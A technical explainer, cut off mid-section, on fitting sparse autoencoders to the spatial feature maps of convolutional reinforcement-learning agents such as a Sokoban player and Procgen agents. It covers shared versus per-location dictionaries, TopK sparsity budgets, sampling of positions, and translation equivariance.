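# Convolutional sparse autoencoders for the spatial feature maps of reinforcement-learning agents

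## Background: convolutional agents, feature maps and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope these directions are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Most work with SAEs concerns language models, where each fragment of text has a single activation vector at a given layer. In agents that learn to act from images, convolutional layers instead produce a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, so anyone fitting an SAE to such a layer has to decide how to feed it the grid. A convolutional SAE applies the same learned directions at every position on the grid.

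### From image to action

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its rewards grow. At every time step an image-based agent receives an observation (the image) and has to pick an action. Many such agents consist of one neural network with two outputs. The policy, or actor, assigns a probability to each available action. The value, or critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, define it as the expected sum of future rewards,

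$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $x$ is the current state, $r_t$ the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. The value estimate helps during training, as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the policy chooses moves.

The running example here is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares inside a walled room. A single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 1.29 million parameters on levels of 10 × 10 tiles with four boxes each. The observation is a 10 × 10 colour image with one pixel per tile. Two convolutional layers encode the image, followed by three ConvLSTM layers, which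 are recurrent layers that carry a grid of activations from one time step to the next and update it by convolution. Each ConvLSTM layer keeps a hidden state of 32 numbers for every cell of a 10 × 10 grid. The network flattens the last layer's grid into a list of 3,200 numbers, passes them through a fully connected layer of 256 units, and computes the action probabilities and the value estimate from the outputs of that layer.

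### Feature maps

The activations of one convolutional layer for one input form a feature map, which is a grid of $H \times W$ positions with $C$ channels at each. For one hidden state of the Sokoban agent, $H = W = 10$ and $C = 32$. The 32 channel values at one position form a vector that describes one tile and some of its surroundings. The values of one channel across all positions form a 10 × 10 picture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies such pictures from a maze agent with 128 channels on a 16 × 16 grid. Channel 55 of that agent has its positive activations where the maze's piece of cheese lies.

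What ties the positions together is that one filter computes a channel everywhere. For a 3 × 3 filter, before any nonlinearity,

$$y_{i,j,c} = b_c + \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}\sum_{c'} w_{u,v,c',c}\; a_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c'},$$

where $a$ is the incoming feature map and $y$ the outgoing one. The weights $w$ depend on the offsets $u$ and $v$ and on the two channels, and nowhere on $i$ or $j$. With 32 incoming channels, a filter has 9 × 32 = 288 weights and a bias, and the same 289 numbers serve all 100 positions.

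Stride, padding and pooling affect how the grid changes size between layers. The stride is the step by which the filter moves, so a filter with a stride of 2 visits every other position and halves the height and width. Padding is a border, usually of zeros, that the layer adds around its input. Without padding, a 3 × 3 filter would shrink a 10 × 10 map to 8 × 8. At a corner of the zero-padded map, five of the filter's nine weights multiply zeros. Pooling replaces each small window of positions with one number per channel, the largest value (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling).

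Much of the other evidence on agents comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). An algorithm generates new levels for each game, and the agent sees 64 × 64 colour images and chooses among 15 actions. The usual network for Procgen comes from the IMPALA system of Espeholt and colleagues. It stacks three blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution, a max pooling of stride 2 and two residual blocks (pairs of convolutions whose output the network adds back to their input). It then flattens the result and feeds it to a 256-unit layer, with an actor and a critic on top.

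The three blocks have 16, 32 and 32 channels, and pooling shrinks the grid from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. Flattening gives 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 parameters in this network, about 84% of them in the single fully connected layer after the flattening. The layers before it apply the same filters everywhere, but the fully connected layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the same activation can affect the policy differently on the left of the screen than on the right.

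### Why a channel may mix several meanings

Studying a feature map one channel at a time works only to the extent that each channel represents one property of the input. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation. A network may represent a feature, or property of the input, as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. It may also represent more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

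In their opening demonstration, Elhage and colleagues train networks that compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and apply a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) to the output. When all the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up some of the others. They call this interference, and it causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together.

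A simple example has two features in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be non-negative and mostly zero, and store them as the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ returns $f_1$ exactly whenever $f_2$ is zero, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ returns $f_2$ exactly whenever $f_1$ is zero. Errors arise only when both are active. If each is active independently with probability $p$, both are active with probability $p^2$, while the total variance falls only in proportion to $p$, so the unexplained fraction approaches zero as the features become rarer. By contrast, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), states that no linear decoder recovers more than half the variance of each feature in this case, however sparse the features are.

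The 32-channel layer in the running example could represent more than 32 separate facts about a tile, in which case the facts couldn't each have their own channel. The layer doesn't necessarily do this, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. They also list convolutional neurons among the cases with a "privileged basis", where the nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, which makes features more likely to align with channels during training. A channel with mixed meanings is weak evidence of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues note, rotating perfectly orthogonal features away from the channel axes also mixes meanings within a channel. The amount of mixing has to be checked for each agent. In the Sokoban agent, every feature that Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret was already in a single channel.

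### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose a researcher has collected many activation vectors $x$ of dimension $d$. The standard SAE, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

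The code $z$ has $n$ coordinates, called latents, and $n is usually much larger than $d$. A latent is active on an input when its value exceeds zero. Each latent's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom, a term from dictionary learning, and the set of all atoms is the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b_{\text{pre}}$ plus a weighted sum of the active latents' atoms. The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. An expansion factor of 16 gives 512 latents for the 32 channels at one position of the Sokoban map.

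Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, pushes most of them to zero. Atoms normally have length 1, as in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025). Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent and doubling the length of its atom.

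The L1 penalty has a known defect. What one wants to limit is the number of active latents, and the penalty limits their total size instead, so it also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

with the squared error as the main loss. On language-model activations this gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of hunting for a good $\lambda$. The price is that every input gets the same $k$. A variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that some inputs can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer. On a Sokoban grid that flexibility sounds useful,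 since a stretch of plain wall presumably needs fewer atoms than a box beside a target.

A few measurements recur in all this work. L0 is the number of latents active at once. On a grid it needs a unit, because a TopK SAE with $k = 8$ that runs at each of the 100 positions has an L0 of 8 per position and 800 per feature map. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces,

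$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so an SAE that always outputs the mean scores zero. A high score is easy to over-read. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly, with one atom for each possible activation, and teach nobody anything.

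A dead latent is one that never activates on the data. Dead latents waste capacity, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. Latents can die when the mean activation is large compared with the variation around it. Under TopK, a latent has to rank among the top $k$ on at least one input, and a large mean makes the ranking nearly the same for every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates that, in the extreme case, 99.2% of latents are dead for randomly drawn encoder weights with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents.

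The word "latent" is deliberately weaker than "feature". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes on the same language-model activations. The larger SAEs have some latents for information that the smaller ones miss, and others that merely combine several of the smaller ones' latents. The paper illustrates such combinations with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one. The sparsity term is lower with the nine, though few people would call "blue square" a basic unit. Position can combine with object type in the same way. "Box" and "box in the third row, fourth column" are both possible latents, and which of them an SAE can learn depends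 on how its designer handles the grid.

### What counts as one sample

The training sample for the 256-unit layer near the end of an agent is the one vector that each observation produces. For a 10 × 10 × 32 feature map, the sample can be a single position, the whole map, or an intermediate size such as a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which has 288 numbers. Using single positions gives 100 samples of 32 numbers per map, but the SAE never receives two neighbouring positions together. Using the whole map gives one sample of 3,200 numbers, but the SAE must then learn from data that a box in one corner is related to a box in another.

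Taufeeque and colleagues faced the same choice with linear probes, which are linear models that predict a named quantity from activations. Their probes for the agent's value estimate explained at least 97.7% of its variance from the whole grid, and between 41.0% and 79.2% from single squares, depending on the layer. Averaging the activations over all squares worked nearly as well as using the whole grid, so single squares probably lack a total across the board, and the exact arrangement of the board may matter little for this quantity.

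A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can handle the positions in a feature map in three ways. A shared dictionary treats each position as a sample and uses the same set of atoms, each a vector of $C$ numbers, at every position. This is equivalent to an SAE built from 1 × 1 convolutions, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs this way. A per-location dictionary fits a separate set of atoms to each position, so atoms for the top-left corner need not resemble those for the centre. A convolutional dictionary uses atoms that each cover a block of neighbouring positions, such as 3 × 3 × 32 numbers. The decoder can place these atoms anywhere on the grid and add them up where they overlap.

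## One dictionary shared by all positions

The simplest design does not use the grid during SAE training. A researcher splits every feature map into one vector per position, trains one ordinary SAE on these vectors, and then applies that SAE at every position of new maps.

### From feature map to latent maps

To split a feature map into vectors, the researcher moves the channel axis to the end and flattens the two spatial axes into one list of positions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes this step for ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose last feature map has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Each aircraft photograph therefore gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers. The SAE's input does not include the row and column of each vector.

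The researcher pools the vectors from many images and shuffles them. Neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields (the regions of the observation that can influence them), so their vectors are similar. Without shuffling, a batch made from a few whole maps would contain far fewer independent examples than vectors. Training then proceeds as for any SAE, with $d = C$.

After training, the encoder runs at every position of a new map $a$:

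$$z_{i,j,m} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_m + \sum_{c} W_{m,c}\, a_{i,j,c}\Big),$$

where $m$ numbers the latents and $b_m$ absorbs the subtraction of $b_{\text{pre}}$. For a fixed $m$, the values over all $i$ and $j$ form a 10 × 10 picture of where that latent is active. An SAE with 512 latents thus turns 32 pictures into 512 mostly blank ones.

This encoder is a 1 × 1 convolution with $C$ incoming and $n$ outgoing channels, followed by a ReLU, and the decoder is a 1 × 1 convolution from $n$ channels back to $C$. In the formula for a 3 × 3 filter, the offsets $u$ and $v$ run from −1 to 1. In a 1 × 1 filter, both are always 0, so the filter computes a weighted sum over the channels of one position, with the same weights everywhere. The training objective is also the same, because the squared error of a whole map is the sum of the squared errors at its positions, and the L1 penalty adds up in the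 same way. Training two 1 × 1 layers on whole maps therefore differs from training an ordinary SAE on a shuffled list of vectors only in what goes into each batch. With 32 channels and 512 latents, both versions have 33,312 parameters, whatever the size of the grid. None of the parameters depend on $i$ or $j$, so shifting the feature map shifts the latent maps in the same way, a property called translation equivariance.

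The equivalence requires only that the nonlinearity act on each position separately. ReLU and a TopK applied within each position meet this condition, but a TopK that ranks latents across the whole map does not.

An atom in this design is a vector of $C$ numbers, so it cannot by itself describe an arrangement of several positions. Makhzani and Frey (2014) raise this objection to dictionaries trained on small image patches in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, and give 1 × 1 patches as the extreme case. The objection is decisive for raw pixels, where a 1 × 1 patch is only a colour, but weaker for a feature map, where earlier layers have already mixed each position with its surroundings. A shared dictionary can have an atom for "box beside a target" if the Sokoban agent computes this at the box's square, but if the agent represents the box at one square and the target at the next, two latents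 activate at different squares and a person has to notice the pattern.

The SAE treats an atom as the same feature at every position. Makhzani and Frey trained a fully connected autoencoder on whole images of faces and got separate filters for the same mouths and noses at different locations. A shared dictionary needs only one atom for each mouth or nose. Sharing the dictionary also makes interventions easy to define. Sharma sets a latent to zero, either at the single position where it is most active or at all 49 positions, then decodes the result and runs the rest of the classifier on it. As controls, Sharma removes a random latent and, separately, encodes and decodes without removing anything, since imperfect reconstruction alone can change the classifier's output. The latents only partly correspond to single concepts. One responds mostly to rear landing gear, sometimes to the area around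 the engines, and only on Boeing 737s.

### The recipe from InceptionV1

Agent researchers took their version of this design from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. An earlier project had tried to reverse engineer the network neuron by neuron but ran into polysemantic neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later applied SAEs to the network's first five layers. The master's thesis behind *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, on the Procgen game Heist, used SAEs built from 1 × 1 convolutions and cited Gorton's paper as the model for them.

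Gorton sampled activations at 10 positions in each image from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained, and shuffled them. The SAE processed 5 billion activations over about 500 passes through this data. Roughly 10 million of them were therefore distinct, which is still a lot for SAEs this small.

Gorton sampled the 10 positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations, because he did not want to use compute on modelling small ones. Most positions in InceptionV1 produce small activations, for example on backgrounds.

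The loss came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_m z_m \lVert d_m \rVert_2,$$

where $d_m$ is the atom of latent $m$. Because the penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its atom, the atoms no longer need a fixed length of 1. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its earlier setup, though the team had not tested every change separately. It also raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, and ended with fewer than 1% of latents dead. All of that was on language models.

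Gorton's default settings varied by layer:

| Layer | Penalty $\lambda$ | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2× |
| conv2d1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4× |
| conv2d2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4× |
| mixed3a | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8× |
| mixed3b | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8× |

The expansion factors are a reasonable starting point for another network, but the penalties are a poor one because the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by $s$ multiplies the squared error by $s^2$ and the penalty by $s$, so $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by $s$ to keep the same balance. Anthropic's default of $\lambda = 5$ is more than a million times most of the values in the table, but it applies to data rescaled so that the average activation vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. Anyone applying the recipe to a game agent would need to tune $\lambda$ until L0 and explained variance look sensible,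 or rescale the data first.

InceptionV1's mixed layers run several convolutions of different sizes in parallel and stack their outputs. Gorton trained on only one branch per layer, the 3 × 3 branch in mixed3a and the 5 × 5 branch in mixed3b, reasoning that a feature is probably in the branch whose filter size suits it best. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained on whole layers instead, citing Gorton's observation that superposition across branches is significant. Training on one branch would capture only part of a feature spread over two. The usual Procgen network has no parallel branches, so agent researchers don't face this problem.

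### What the dictionaries found

Gorton uses examples to support three claims about SAEs: they find interpretable latents where no single neuron is interpretable, find curve detectors that earlier neuron-by-neuron work had missed, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

Evidence for the first claim includes a latent in conv2d1 that responds to brightness gradients. Neuron 44, which contributes most to this latent, could not previously be classified. The SAE splits it into latents for brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrasts and edge-like textures. In mixed3b, a neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side splits into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. To avoid judging a latent only by the images that activate it most strongly, Gorton sampled examples from ten evenly spaced ranges of activation, from zero to the maximum.

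InceptionV1's curve detectors are a well-studied family of neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Together they cover most orientations, with some gaps. Gorton drew synthetic curves of varying orientation and radius and measured how strongly the latents responded. Some latents closely matched known neurons, while others responded to curves at the orientations those neurons miss.

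The neuron mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE splits it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents grew. The growth is more informative than the fall, because a higher penalty normally shrinks all activations.

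A small calculation suggests why this would happen. Suppose a left curve produces the activation $e + u$, where $e$ is the direction of neuron 359, $u$ is the contribution of other neurons, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE that uses one atom for $e$ and another for $u$ has a penalty of 2, while one that uses a single atom along $e + u$ has a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$. The same holds for the right curve with a different $u$. The shared atom for $e$ is the double-curve latent. Increasing the penalty's weight favours replacing it with a separate atom for each curve, so the split depends on a setting that the researcher chooses. Three SAEs and one neuron are also too few to generalise from.

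Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents the cases as examples of a probable wider trend, but does not defend that trend systematically. The paper is good evidence that a shared dictionary *can* find features that are not apparent in single channels, but it does not establish how often this happens or for what share of the latents.

### New detectors, or slices of one curve

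Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) propose in *Structuring Sparsity* that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of a curve as a closed loop in a low-dimensional part of activation space. An SAE atom is a single direction and can cover only a short slice of the loop, so the SAE uses a separate atom for each slice. On this view, the new curve detectors Gorton found are more like finer slices of the loop than detectors that had been missing.

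If $K$ atoms are spaced equally around a circle and only one can be active at a time, the worst-placed orientation lies halfway between two atoms, at an angle of $\pi/K$ from each. The best single atom leaves a fraction $\sin^2(\pi/K)$ of that orientation's squared length unexplained, which is 15% for 8 atoms and 4% for 16. Adding atoms always reduces this error, so the number of curve detectors depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

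Fel and colleagues tested their proposal with an SAE variant that groups latents into blocks. Sparsity limits how many blocks are active, but an active block can use any combination of its directions. One block of 16 dimensions stayed active for curves of every orientation. They decomposed its output over a full 360° turn of the curve into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. As a control, they fed the block a pure once-per-turn signal with matched noise, and the second and third waves dropped to 0.04% each, so these waves come from the network. They could also explain why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations.

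This is strong evidence that the curve responses belong together, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that having many detectors is an artifact of the SAE. InceptionV1's own neurons also divide up the circle, and the network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, so some of the division exists in the network even without an SAE. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, where much of this work was done, describes a middle case called dilution, in which latents cover overlapping regions of a curved structure. SAEs trained on real networks showed this pattern.

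A game agent could have similar loops, such as one for the direction from the player to a goal. The sensible response is to look for groups of latents that fire in neighbouring conditions, and to be sceptical of counts. If an SAE finds twelve direction detectors, that number may reflect the expansion factor more than the agent.

### How many latents each position gets

Gorton's L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary, so a plain background position can use few and a busy one many. The newer TopK SAEs fix that number at $k$. In a replication on language models, Anthropic saw a significant benefit from switching from the L1 penalty to TopK, which is a good reason to use it. However, using TopK on a grid requires deciding what $k$ applies to.

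The most direct way to apply TopK to a feature map is to keep the same number of latents, $k$, at every position. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) used this rule in a convolutional autoencoder for handwritten characters, where the filters compete separately at each position. Bozoukov's SAEs for InceptionV1 keep 32 latents at each position they process.

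The fixed rule activates more latents than empty background needs. Take a Sokoban map with 100 positions and $k = 8$, so 800 active latents, and suppose that 80 of the positions are plain wall or floor that 2 latents each would describe well. The rule activates 640 latents there, 480 more than needed. Because TopK must activate 8 latents at every position, the extra ones correct tiny errors, which fills their activation maps with faint activity that a person then tries to interpret. The other 20 positions, which contain the boxes, the targets and the player, get only 8 latents each.

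Pooling the budget over the map fixes this. The SAE computes all $n \times H \times W$ values and keeps the $k \times H \times W$ largest, wherever they are. In the example, the plain positions could use 2 latents each and the other 20 could use 32 each, for the same total of 800. BatchTopK, with positions as its samples, pools the budget over the whole batch, so a crowded board can also use more latents than an empty one.

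Makhzani and Frey used another rule, which keeps only the largest value in each latent's activation map, so that every latent fires exactly once per image. They then keep only the strongest few percent of these values across a batch. This would suit Sokoban poorly during training, because a level has four boxes and a "box" latent could mark only one of them.

When positions compete for a pooled budget, a change in one corner of the board can switch off a latent in the opposite corner, even if the activation there hasn't changed. Language-model researchers can mostly ignore this problem, but on a grid it means that the SAE is no longer a pair of 1 × 1 convolutions, and a latent's value at a position no longer depends only on the activation vector there. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* solves the equivalent problem between samples with a fixed threshold. After training, one records the smallest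 positive value that survives in each of many batches and averages these values to get a threshold $\theta$. From then on, the SAE keeps every latent above $\theta$ and zeroes the rest, so an input's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). On a grid, the threshold also makes each position independent of the others again, which restores the 1 × 1 form. A researcher who pools the budget during training should therefore always switch to the threshold before reading latent maps or intervening on them.

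BatchTopK was tested on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, so how much it helps on feature maps has to be inferred. In those tests, it reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. It used a single latent on some samples and more than 80 on others. The samples with the fewest latents were mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. A patch of blank wall seems comparable, so it may also need few latents.

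A pooled budget calls for caution because it favors the largest latents, and latents scale with the activations they encode. A position whose vector is ten times as long produces latents roughly ten times as large and takes most of the budget. If the agent's decision depends on a weak signal at one position, the SAE may assign that position no active latents. Reporting L0 and reconstruction error separately for walls, floor, boxes and the player would show whether this happens.

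### Which positions to train on

Sampling by size has a similar bias and a clearer formula. If $a_{i,j}$ is the vector at a position, Gorton's rule draws it with probability

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert a_{i,j} \rVert}{\sum_{i',j'} \lVert a_{i',j'} \rVert}.$$

Suppose an image has 90 background positions with vectors of length 1 and 10 object positions with vectors of length 9. Both groups have a total length of 90, so sampling in proportion to length draws half the training samples from objects that occupy a tenth of the image. A latent that fires at every object position and nowhere else fires on 50% of the training samples but only 10% of the positions in the real map. Explained variance also changes, because it is measured on a mixture of positions that no actual feature map has.

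The distortion is harmless if the researcher measures everything afterwards on complete maps. The researcher can also correct the loss during training by weighting each sample by $1/p_{i,j}$, but that restores the emphasis on the background, which the sampling was partly meant to reduce.

Bozoukov's variant is more restrictive. It uses only the 10 positions with the largest vectors in each image, because most of the others are background, and this gives about a billion training vectors per SAE. Reweighting can't correct for this selection, because the other positions are never sampled. The SAE never trains on a typical background vector, so its latents' activations there are extrapolations. This matters when someone draws a latent's full map. Bozoukov reports latents in mixed4b and mixed4c that seem to respond only to animals on one side of the picture, or facing one way. If the side of the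 picture really matters, then the channels contain some information about position, and a shared dictionary can pick it up. But a claim about where a latent fires needs evidence from all positions, including those with small vectors.

There is little reason to sample positions when the grid is small. With a 224-pixel image, InceptionV1 has 112 × 112 positions in its first layer and 28 × 28 in mixed3b. But the last convolutional map of the usual Procgen network has only 64 positions, and the Sokoban agent's maps have 100. Sharma used all 49 positions of every aircraft photograph. Agent researchers can normally use every position too and, if compute is short, drop whole frames rather than individual positions.

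### From photographs to game frames

The cutting, shuffling, 1 × 1 form and decoder-norm scaling apply to agents unchanged. Other parts of the method depend on properties of photographs.

Gorton's sampling relies on backgrounds producing small activations, which may not hold in an agent. In the Heist agent, strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze where the agent still has to go, so the largest activation vectors may not be at objects. Plotting the vectors' lengths over a few dozen frames is enough to check this.

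Game backgrounds also repeat exactly, unlike those in photographs. Two wall tiles, for example, can have identical pixels. In a feedforward network, two positions have identical vectors if their receptive fields contain the same pixels and line up the same way with any strides or pooling, provided both positions are away from the border. The training set can therefore contain the same few vectors many times. These vectors dominate the squared error and pull the mean towards themselves, and a large mean is one cause of dead latents. Removing most duplicates helps, but frequencies then have to be measured on the original frames, as with sampling by size.

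Successive frames cause a related problem because they are nearly identical. In Sokoban, pushing a box changes at most three of the 100 pixels, one each for the tile the player leaves, the tile the player enters and the tile the box enters. A million frames from long episodes thus contain much less variety than a million photographs. Shuffling spreads the near-copies over different batches but adds no new information. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), using TopK or BatchTopK amounts to assuming that the codes of different samples are independent, and frames from one episode strongly violate that assumption. The practical remedy is to collect a few frames from each of many levels. The test set should also come from separate levels, because otherwise frames from one episode can end up in both the training and test sets, and the SAE gets tested on near-copies of its training data.

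The most important difference is probably the number of channels. The later *mixed* layers of InceptionV1, where Bozoukov worked, have roughly 500 to 800 channels. The usual Procgen network has at most 32, and *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) still uses the same channel widths. Settings that are sparse for InceptionV1 may therefore not be sparse for the Procgen network. In 32 dimensions, any vector that a dictionary can build with non-negative weights can be built that way from at most 32 atoms, however large the dictionary is. Bozoukov's $k = 32$ would therefore impose no restriction on a 32-channel map.

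An SAE on so few channels can also score well by copying. With an expansion factor of 2, it can give each channel one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, and reconstruct the input perfectly. Makhzani and Frey saw copying in convolutional autoencoders that had no sparsity constraint. On images of house numbers, 16 filters learned to make 16 copies of the input, even when training randomly removed a fifth of the pixels and half of the hidden units. A sparsity penalty discourages copying only if some other dictionary incurs a smaller penalty. In the Sokoban agent, where the interpretable features already sat in single channels, copying might even be the right answer, but then the SAE has added nothing. To check for copying, one can compute the cosine similarity between each atom and the 32 channel axes. A value near 1 or −1 means that the latent copies that channel.

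## What translation equivariance requires, and where agents break it

Using a shared dictionary assumes that a vector of channel values means the same thing everywhere on the grid. The dictionary treats every position identically, but the agent usually does so only partly, and the differences between positions show up in the latents.

### The dictionary's equivariance and the agent's

Write $T_{p,q}$ for the operation that moves a grid down by $p$ rows and right by $q$ columns, so that $(T_{p,q}\,a)_{i,j} = a_{i-p,\,j-q}$. A function $F$ is translation equivariant, in the definition that Zhang (2019) uses in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, if

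$$F(T_{p,q}\,x) = T_{p,q}\,F(x) \quad \text{for all } p, q.$$

A map $F$ is translation equivariant if shifting the input and then applying $F$ gives the same result as applying $F$ and then shifting the output. It is translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged, so $F(T_{p,q}\,x) = F(x)$, where $T_{p,q}$ is the shift. The proofs assume that the grid wraps around, so whatever moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

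The encoder $E$ of a shared dictionary applies one function $e$ at every position, $E(a)_{i,j} = e(a_{i,j})$. Therefore

$$E(T_{p,q}\,a)_{i,j} = e(a_{i-p,\,j-q}) = E(a)_{i-p,\,j-q} = \big(T_{p,q}\,E(a)\big)_{i,j}.$$

A convolutional encoder also takes in the neighbours of each position, with weights $W_{u,v}$ for each offset:

$$E(T_{p,q}\,a)_{i,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{u,v} W_{u,v}\,a_{i+u-p,\,j+v-q}\Big) = E(a)_{i-p,\,j-q}.$$

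Both proofs work because the weights and bias don't depend on $i$ and $j$, and the same argument applies to the decoders. A per-location dictionary has a separate encoder $e_{i,j}$ at each position. Shifting the map before encoding gives $e_{i,j}(a_{i-p,\,j-q})$, and shifting the codes after encoding gives $e_{i-p,\,j-q}(a_{i-p,\,j-q})$. These agree on every map only if the two encoders are identical, and there is no reason to expect that when they are trained separately. Even if the dictionaries at two positions contained the same atoms, the atoms would probably be in a different order.

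The shared dictionary satisfies a stronger condition than translation equivariance. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that any permutation of the positions permutes the codes in the same way and leaves the loss unchanged. Scrambling the 100 squares of a Sokoban map, for example, gives the same codes in scrambled order. Mencattini et al. regard this as a defect because the objective does not favor a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces of it. A 3 × 3 convolutional encoder commutes with shifts but not with scrambling.

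None of this concerns the agent. Let $F$ now be the part of the agent that turns an observation into a feature map, and let $N$ be its total stride, the product of the strides of all layers so far. The agent's map is equivariant to shifts of the observation if

$$F(T_{Np,\,Nq}\,x) = T_{p,q}\,F(x).$$

A latent map moves along with a box on the screen only if the equations for $E$ and $F$ both hold. The equation for $E$ holds by construction because the dictionary is shared and encodes each position separately, but the equation for $F$ is an empirical claim about a trained network. Any mismatch in the codes after a shift must therefore come from the agent.

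### Padding

Real maps don't wrap around, and zero padding lets a filter detect the edge. Suppose a filter copies the value of each pixel's left-hand neighbour in a row, $y_i = x_{i-1}$. A single bright pixel produces one active output, unless it is the last pixel in the row. Its output would then fall outside the map, so every output is zero. The maximum over the row therefore reveals whether the pixel is at the right edge, even though the filter is the same everywhere. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, built a two-dimensional version with one 5 × 5 filter, a ReLU and global max pooling. It perfectly distinguished a patch in the top left from the same patch in the bottom right.

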